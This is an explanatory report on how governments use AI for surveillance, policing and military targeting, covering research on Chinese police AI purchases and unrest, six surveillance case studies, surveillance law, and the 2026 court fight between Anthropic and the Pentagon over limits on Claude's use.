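The most careful test of whether such technology helps a government comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined data on unrest with data on government contracts. They used a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats of action. They then matched the finance ministry's database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

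They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter. When a prefecture had about 18 more episodes of unrest in a quarter (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, and the increase faded after one quarter. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

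Something else, such as a local economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police budgets. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. One example was thunder on a day when people elsewhere in China were protesting. Unrest predicted by the weather also led to more purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

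Places buy police AI in response to unrest, so a simple comparison would make the AI look like a cause of protest. To test whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues measured how strongly prefectures reacted to weather that favours protest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In one with a stock one standard deviation larger, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the effect did not come from local governments being richer or better run.

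The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Where agencies had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half, while cameras alone did not produce one. But in average weather, prefectures with more of both had more unrest, probably because unrest had prompted the purchases. The technology seems to have made flare-ups smaller without ending the underlying unrest.

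Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that desk officers made up a larger share of the new recruits. These findings are some of the only statistical support for Forethought's argument that AI lets rulers manage with fewer helpers, though those forces still employed many officers.

Other limits come from the data. News reports miss some protests, and local officials may suppress coverage where they also invest in control. Beraja and colleagues compared their protest counts with those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and found similar levels. A contract does not prove that police used the software well, and the researchers inferred political motives from the timing of purchases. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their records end before language models could read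 messages at scale, so the study provides little evidence about such surveillance.

### What the suppliers gained

Within two years of winning a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of almost half. Some were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues think access to police data may be one reason, since a company can reuse what it learns from millions of faces. They found no sign that companies without contracts lost out. A government that buys these tools to keep control may therefore help the industry grow, and the industry can then supply it with better ones.

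Contract winners also became 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a tripling, but they found only 176 export deals among all the companies.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021. China had the most, with 250, and the United States had 215. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while strong democracies averaged 1.6 with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones.

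Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced Chinese technology in those years, which suggests that they wanted surveillance in particular. Their political institutions weakened around the time of the purchases, but this does not show that the technology caused the decline. A government already dismantling its institutions would probably buy surveillance technology too. American companies may have been less likely to announce sales to repressive governments, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the comparison without the United States and got similar results.

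Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, think China's exports of surveillance equipment may matter more than its own use of it. China built its system over decades on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. A government without that network can now buy much of the equipment ready-made, though it would still lack the network itself. They expect the greatest change in countries that are partly democratic.

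### Six systems in six countries

Statistics on contracts cannot show how a system operates day to day. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use. It draws on procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots, press investigations and the accounts of people the systems affected.

| System | Place | Purpose | What the researchers found |
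|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read car number plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Police gave vague reasons for searches |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Help 13 police forces find suspects in the street | Operators had wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Find possible welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
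| Lavender | Gaza (Israeli army) | Recommend people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a check; the army says they verify targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combine records on residents and flag people to police | It used arbitrary signs of danger, such as facial expressions |
| Sfera | Moscow | Take metro fares by face recognition | Police used it to detain protesters |

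Sania and colleagues looked for six features of authoritarian practice in each system:

- **Coercive capacity:** the executive controls force and other ways of compelling people.
- **Accountability erosion:** oversight becomes weaker or disappears.
- **Symbolic safeguards:** checks exist but do not restrain anyone.
- **Information control:** the state dominates information channels, including through invasive monitoring.
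- **Anticipatory repression:** officials punish or intimidate people before they act.
- **Boundary control:** officials sort people into groups and deny some of them rights.

Moscow introduced its Sfera system as a faster way to pay, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. People who had protested in the past also reported that police arrested them before public holidays, when no protest had begun. In Xinjiang, where surveillance mainly targets the Uyghur minority, advanced cameras fed data into a system that used simple rules, not machine learning, to determine whom to detain. The weakness of the AI did not protect people, because officials did not need accurate predictions to detain them.

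The Flock cameras matter most for democracies because no single authority runs them. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens buy the cameras and own the footage, usually without legal or ethical training. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities, and the company connects them to state and national police databases. Some of these databases reportedly contain outdated records, which can lead officers to stop innocent drivers.

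Police officers have to record why they search the Flock network of number-plate cameras, but investigations found entries too vague for an auditor to check. Federal agencies can also get round state laws on number-plate data through informal sharing between camera owners and police. Sania and colleagues cite an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which reported that a Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Flock itself cannot detect such misuse. If a town cancels its contract, cameras in neighbouring towns still record its residents when they drive through.

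Sania and colleagues had expected the features to vary greatly between democracies and autocracies, but they found some of them in every type of government. This is a useful warning, but it does not mean that the systems are equally dangerous everywhere. The researchers looked only for features that assist repression and left those that restrain it for later work. They also chose six well-documented cases, which cannot show how common such problems are. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones. Courts and journalists can still try to enforce safeguards that exist only on paper.

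Amsterdam's case supports that view. The city piloted SlimmeCheck, published the results and abandoned the system after audits of its bias. Officials had evidence that it performed worse than the existing method. Lavender may also be out of use, though nobody has confirmed this. The other four systems are still expanding.

### Immigration, police and intelligence agencies

US immigration enforcement is a clear recent example of AI applied to political speech. In March 2025, Reuters reported, citing Axios, that officials were using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) links this programme, "Catch and Revoke", to wider data collection for border and immigration policing. Bernard mentions tools for identifying people to deport. Neither Privacy International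 nor Bernard gives figures for how many decisions depended on AI or how often it misclassified a post.

The campaign group Open Rights Group reported in October 2026 that the British Home Office was using AI in immigration work with little public notice. According to UA.News' *ORG заявила про приховане застосування ШІ у МВС Британії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian story, the uses include spotting sham marriages, estimating asylum seekers' ages, examining new arrivals' phones and summarising their interviews. The Home Office replied that trained staff decide asylum claims and that AI only helps them handle the records. A summary can still affect a decision if it omits a detail the claim depends on.

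Much less is known about intelligence agencies. Privacy International, a campaign group, studied the British agencies using leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. The former heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. In December 2026, MI6's current chief, Blaise Metreweli, said the agency had been an early adopter of AI, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The British government has announced £330 million over four years for a fund that invests in technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI.

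Privacy International's more serious claims are inferences. It says the agencies can "likely" analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. It also suspects that most other countries' agencies use AI with few restrictions. These are reasonable guesses, because commercial software can already do most of these things and the agencies have the data. But outsiders can't tell which tools the agencies use on whom, or how often the tools are wrong.

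The Bulwark reports that by 2020, the police departments of Los Angeles and Chicago, New Jersey's attorney general and many Canadian forces had rejected Clearview's facial recognition software. Peter Sloly, a former Ottawa police chief, said chiefs had voluntarily set it aside. A new chief can reverse that decision.

### The calibration dilemma

Several political scientists doubt that AI gives autocrats as much control as these examples suggest. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a ruler who relies on prediction must always choose between two kinds of mistake. If the threshold for labeling people as risky is low, the system flags many harmless people, who may become angry. If the threshold is high, it misses real opponents.

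The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city of ten million people has 1,000 protest organisers.

| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 95% of organisers and 5% of others) | 950 | 50 | 500,000 |
| Medium (80% and 1%) | 800 | 200 | 100,000 |
| High (40% and 0.05%) | 400 | 600 | 5,000 |

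Even at the high threshold, fewer than one in 13 flagged people is an organiser. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. Local officials also manipulate the figures, because their superiors judge them on keeping order.

They argue that this leads to "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's zero-COVID policy. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary of their work, describes how monitoring systems flagged huge numbers of people as possible health risks. In November 2022, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor. On 7 December, the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules.

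The example only partly supports the argument. People were angry about being locked down for weeks, and many would have been angry even if the software had correctly identified every infection. The protests do show that heavy surveillance did not stop a national movement from forming. Carrozza and colleagues make a similar point, citing protest counts from the China Dissent Monitor that show dissent rising as digital control has grown. They attribute the rise to unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, which censorship does not remove.

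The rising count is compatible with the finding that police AI reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues estimated how much smaller local outbreaks of unrest were than they would have been without the technology, and the total can still rise if people have more to protest about. Counts may also rise because researchers get better at finding protests. The monitor's figures are therefore good evidence that the government does not have total control, but weak evidence that surveillance has no effect.

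The calibration dilemma is worst when a system has to predict who will cause trouble. It matters much less when police want to know who attended yesterday's protest, because the people in the pictures were there. Face recognition after the event still produces false matches, but officers start with a crowd of a few thousand instead of a whole city. For the arrests before holidays in Moscow, police used a list of past protesters and did not need to predict anything. This may be why police AI could reduce unrest in China even if it was bad at prediction.

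Language models could also weaken the dilemma, though not remove it. Suppose a model reads the messages of all 100,800 people flagged at the medium threshold in the example, and keeps 90% of the organisers and 1% of the others. The list would shrink to 720 organisers and about 1,000 other people. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both use the same data. Organisers who avoid writing anything down would also escape. A ruler may not care about false alarms if flagged people only receive a warning visit. The dilemma most restricts governments that need to keep the public's goodwill.

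A government that finds its opponents still has to act against them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that the people who carry out a regime's threats can shirk, defect or disobey. Forethought expects AI to remove this check on power eventually. The Chinese hiring figures suggest that surveillance software can replace some patrol work, but the arrests in all these cases still needed officers. During the transition period, AI has done far more to strengthen state surveillance than to reduce the state's need for people to carry out its orders.

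### Self-censorship

Surveillance may have its largest effect on people the police never contact. Someone who thinks the police read private messages may stop criticising the government or attending meetings. Researchers can count arrests and protests, but this effect is harder to measure because there is no record of the messages people decide not to send.

Local governments use face recognition partly to deter people, so some of the reduction in unrest that *AI-tocracy* found may come from fear. The sight of a camera was probably not enough, because cameras without AI did not reduce unrest. People may have feared AI more than ordinary cameras, or police may have caught more of the participants. The study cannot separate these explanations.

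The Bulwark argues that small penalties would silence more people than the threat of prison. A government could use AI to find a person's debts or a child's costly illness, then make it slightly harder for that person to travel or get credit or planning permission. The Bulwark quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who observes that such repression needs fewer people, less physical harassment and less money than the traditional kind. Victims might never learn why a loan was refused, but the penalties would teach people to keep quiet only if the government let them suspect a political reason.

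Citizens who believe that the state sees everything may censor themselves even when the technology is poor and most recordings go unwatched. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They therefore advise democracy activists to explain how often surveillance systems fail. Exaggerated warnings could help the censors, but playing down the risk could get someone arrested, as the Moscow cases show.

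Public silence can also harm rulers. Carrozza and colleagues argue that people who know the state is watching and manipulating them trust its institutions less, and that lower trust is linked to more protest. Officials also get less warning of discontent when people are afraid to speak, so they can mistake caution for support.

### Legal limits and the purchase of data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. But in the 1970s, the Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, under which people lose much of this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Police can therefore often get such information without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court made an exception, holding that police generally need a warrant to demand long-term phone location records from a phone company.

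That ruling concerned police who compelled a company to hand over records. It did not settle whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker, as any advertiser can. According to The Bulwark, there are few legal limits on such purchases. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not pass it in that Congress.

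The case for requiring a warrant to buy personal data is stronger now that AI can combine the data. A record of one visit to a pharmacy reveals little, but a year of locations, purchases and posts can reveal a person's religion, illnesses and friends. Officials reply that criminals and foreign spies can buy the same data, and that a ban would leave the police with less information than an advertising company has. A warrant requirement would still let officials buy data on a person they had grounds to suspect. It would mainly prevent them from buying everyone's data to find suspects, which AI makes practical. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that both courts and lawmakers could act before such surveillance pushes the country towards authoritarianism.

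Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or camera footage. It also lets police use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. The act does not cover systems used only for national security. Britain has no specific law on police face recognition and relies on a patchwork of guidance. Privacy International found that British governments exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules they make. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data also exempts intelligence and law enforcement. These exemptions cover the agencies with the strongest reasons to use AI against political opponents.

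Sania and colleagues recommend deciding before a trial how accurate a system must be, limiting how agencies share data and setting dates for deleting it. Suppliers can impose limits too, as Anthropic tried to do when it refused to let the US government use its models for domestic mass surveillance. Deleting records has an advantage over restricting access to them, because a later government can lift the restrictions. The equipment is harder to get rid of, and Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a country connects face recognition to its national identity database, the network can outlast the government that bought it.

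## Military use and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic also refused to let the US military use Claude for weapons that kill without a person's approval. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a security risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The court files show in unusual detail what the US military wants from AI companies and what it can do to a company that refuses.

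### What armed forces use AI for

Armed forces, like surveillance agencies, collect more data than their analysts can study, so much military AI sorts and summarises drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted messages. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for developing weapons, analysing foreign intelligence and hacking, as the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes.

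Other software picks out possible targets in pictures. In 2024, an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that such software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its results.

In Ukraine, a pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio, which the enemy can jam. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last stretch alone. A fully autonomous weapon also chooses the target itself. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on such weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

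Having a person approve each target may change little if that person has no time to think. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who studies each file and catches 80 of the errors approves 20 wrong targets. If the officer spends only 20 seconds on each target, as analysts reportedly did with names from Israel's Lavender system, and catches 10 errors, the officer approves 90 wrong targets.

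### A contract with two limits

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic had already passed an 18-month check that let it work on top secret projects, and agencies were using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work.

Most of what is known about the terms for military users comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They were looser than the terms for the public, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

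These two limits existed only as written terms. Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see what officials ask it, change how it behaves or switch it off. Anthropic can update the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a contract term that lets a government use a purchased model for anything the law allows. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

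Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to decide on its own whom to kill. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon lost more trust in Anthropic when an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's part in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The court files do not show whether the executive doubted that the operation was legal or that Claude could do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

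### Five days in February and March

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company's products from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

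Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work.

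Michael's four-page memo, the government's only written analysis, is dated Monday 2 March, one working day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the two designations on 3 March, one under a 2010 law on military purchasing and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

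More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. The company estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose half to all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Why the California judge struck one designation down

Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the relevant laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

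Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. To prove First Amendment retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

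Judge Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same two limits had been in place for two years without any recorded complaint about security. The government replied that a refusal to sign would have led to the same result. But it also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, a danger that signing would not have removed.

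She also found that the government had broken the 2010 law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that states its limits openly and offers to leave does not fit that description. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped the claim after Anthropic showed that it did not have the access to do so. The Constitution's guarantee of due process required the government to give the company a chance to respond, and Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake earlier.

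Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority to issue his order, and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the government conceded that Hegseth could not ban all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that the ruling left open the larger question of whether a company's choice of limits on its technology is protected speech.

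### Why the appeals court upheld the other

Under the 2018 law, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one, largely because of how the majority read the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, and so stop it from working as the government needs. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. On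 this reading, the risk was certain, because Anthropic openly says that it does this.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available, and Anthropic said the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract. Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. He doubted that the label had done much extra harm, because investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion. He also found that the government could act first and hear Anthropic's reply later, because it had a legitimate need to move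 quickly (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, add functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
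| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The two readings of the laws can both be right, since Congress used different words. The two findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Both courts knew that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei publicly criticised its policy. Katsas took this to show that the Pentagon cared about the contract and not the criticism, while Judge Lin took it to show that officials were willing to make a deal once they had made an example of the company.

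Anthropic's refusal to sign explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told thousands of contractors to cut every commercial tie with the company, an order that did nothing to secure a military system. Judge Lin's account of that order fits the evidence better. The appeals court was judging the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law, and the contract dispute is a more plausible cause of that exclusion.

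The majority's factual case is also weak in places. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The judges relied instead on the company's control of training and possible updates, and on past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. The California files describe a refusal of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which has stricter filters.

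### The dissent and what is still in force

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows the words "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

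Lawyers who advise contractors see the same problem. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers for not paying. Because the company could "deny" the government access, it might now count as a supply chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

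On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

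Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials were close to finishing the move for classified work. Judge Lin's order permanently blocks the 2010 designation and the wider ban, so other agencies may still buy from Anthropic, and some want to. According to press reports in the California files, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Claude Mythos by April.

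### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

The Pentagon's argument is partly about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for how the country fights, but they did not elect Amodei. If every supplier set its own rules of war, a commander would have to know which company's software was in each system and what it would refuse to do. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called for permission in real time. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a lawyer at a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer writes that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military must be able to rely on what it has bought.

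This is a good argument for not buying Claude, but a weaker one for punishing a company that offered to leave. How much the uncertainty matters depends on how often the limits would apply. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and the government's files contain no case in which the two limits stopped one.

Anthropic argues that limiting use to what is "lawful" excludes little. US agencies can legally buy bulk data on Americans without a warrant, and no US law requires a person to approve each strike. The executive branch also interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and few people could challenge a classified programme in court. Where no law applies, the contract may be the only written limit. Amodei also argued that a company that has tested its model knows better than its customers where the model fails.

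A contract is still a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept its promise, so the limits depended on officials obeying them or on someone inside reporting a breach. The limits could help a military lawyer object to an order, but they applied to only one supplier and lasted only as long as the contract. Congress could write both limits into law, which would answer the Pentagon's objection that a private company should not set them.

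The dispute also tests Forethought's hope that safeguards in contracts would be hard for one side to remove. The government could not remove the two clauses, but it could replace the supplier within months and punish it as a warning to others. The former officials' brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, argues that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

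### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei called the agreement's protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his opinion needs checking against the agreement's terms.

In principles published on 8 July, OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These appear to be the limits over which Anthropic lost its contract, plus one more. OpenAI also says that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

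Such bans seem to conflict with Hegseth's order that every contract must allow any lawful use. They may cover only what US law or Pentagon policy already forbids, in which case they would add little. Or the Pentagon may have accepted terms from OpenAI that it rejected from Anthropic, which would support the claim that the designation was about more than the contract. The full wording of the contracts would settle this.

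Competition weakens any limit that only one company insists on, because the buyer can go to another. Employees may be a stronger check. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. A leader with a fully automated workforce would no longer have to fear that people like them would refuse to cooperate.

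### Government control over new models

The US government also gained influence over AI companies in 2026 through a role in testing their models before release. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order calling for voluntary tests of advanced models, run by the National Security Agency. Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

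Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

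That description seems fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to volunteer for testing. A real licensing law, however, would normally have published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Some control over releases is reasonable, and Amodei has called for it. But the officials who would decide whether a model is safe work for an administration that a federal judge found had retaliated against Anthropic. The withdrawal came less than three months after Judge Lin's first order against the government. The timing does not show that the order led to the withdrawal, but without published standards outsiders cannot rule that out.

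Early access also gives government agencies, for up to 30 days, the same head start in hacking that approved users of restricted models have. The terms that determine whether agencies may use the model for anything besides testing are not public.

### What the records reveal and what stays secret

Lawsuits are an unusually good source on military AI because they force officials to produce internal emails and memos. Without the lawsuits, the public would not know that Michael still expected a deal the day after the designations, or that Anthropic had no way to shut Claude down. But courts collect only the evidence they need to settle the legal question.

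The files show that the Pentagon wanted the freedom to use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons wherever the law allows, but not that it planned to do either. It may have refused the restrictions on principle, which is the reason Hegseth gave in public, or to avoid arguing about borderline cases. The files also do not show what Claude did in the Maduro operation, how often its analysis was wrong, or whether an officer ever overruled it.

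Plans for future weapons are even harder to see. On 30 September, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to recommend which new military technologies the United States should pursue. Musk leads it with Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives. Michael supervises the panel. Three watchdog groups sued in November, arguing that federal law requires such committees to hold open meetings and have a balanced membership (International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026)).

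Congress can demand information that the public cannot get, but Trump has directed federal contractors to tell the White House about such requests and work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. On 23 November, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve Project Meridian's emails, drafts and recordings, but she has not yet decided whether the public may read them.

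## Money, ownership and the political influence of wealthy individuals

Musk, who leads Project Meridian, was the biggest individual donor in the 2026 congressional midterms. He also controls an AI company and a social media platform. A wealthy person in his position can influence politics by spending money on elections, changing what an AI system tells its users, or giving AI the work of employees who might object. Election spending is the best documented of these. Changes to a chatbot sometimes become public because users notice them, and there is little evidence of anyone using AI to get round reluctant staff.

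### The donors

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI industry's spending on the midterms.

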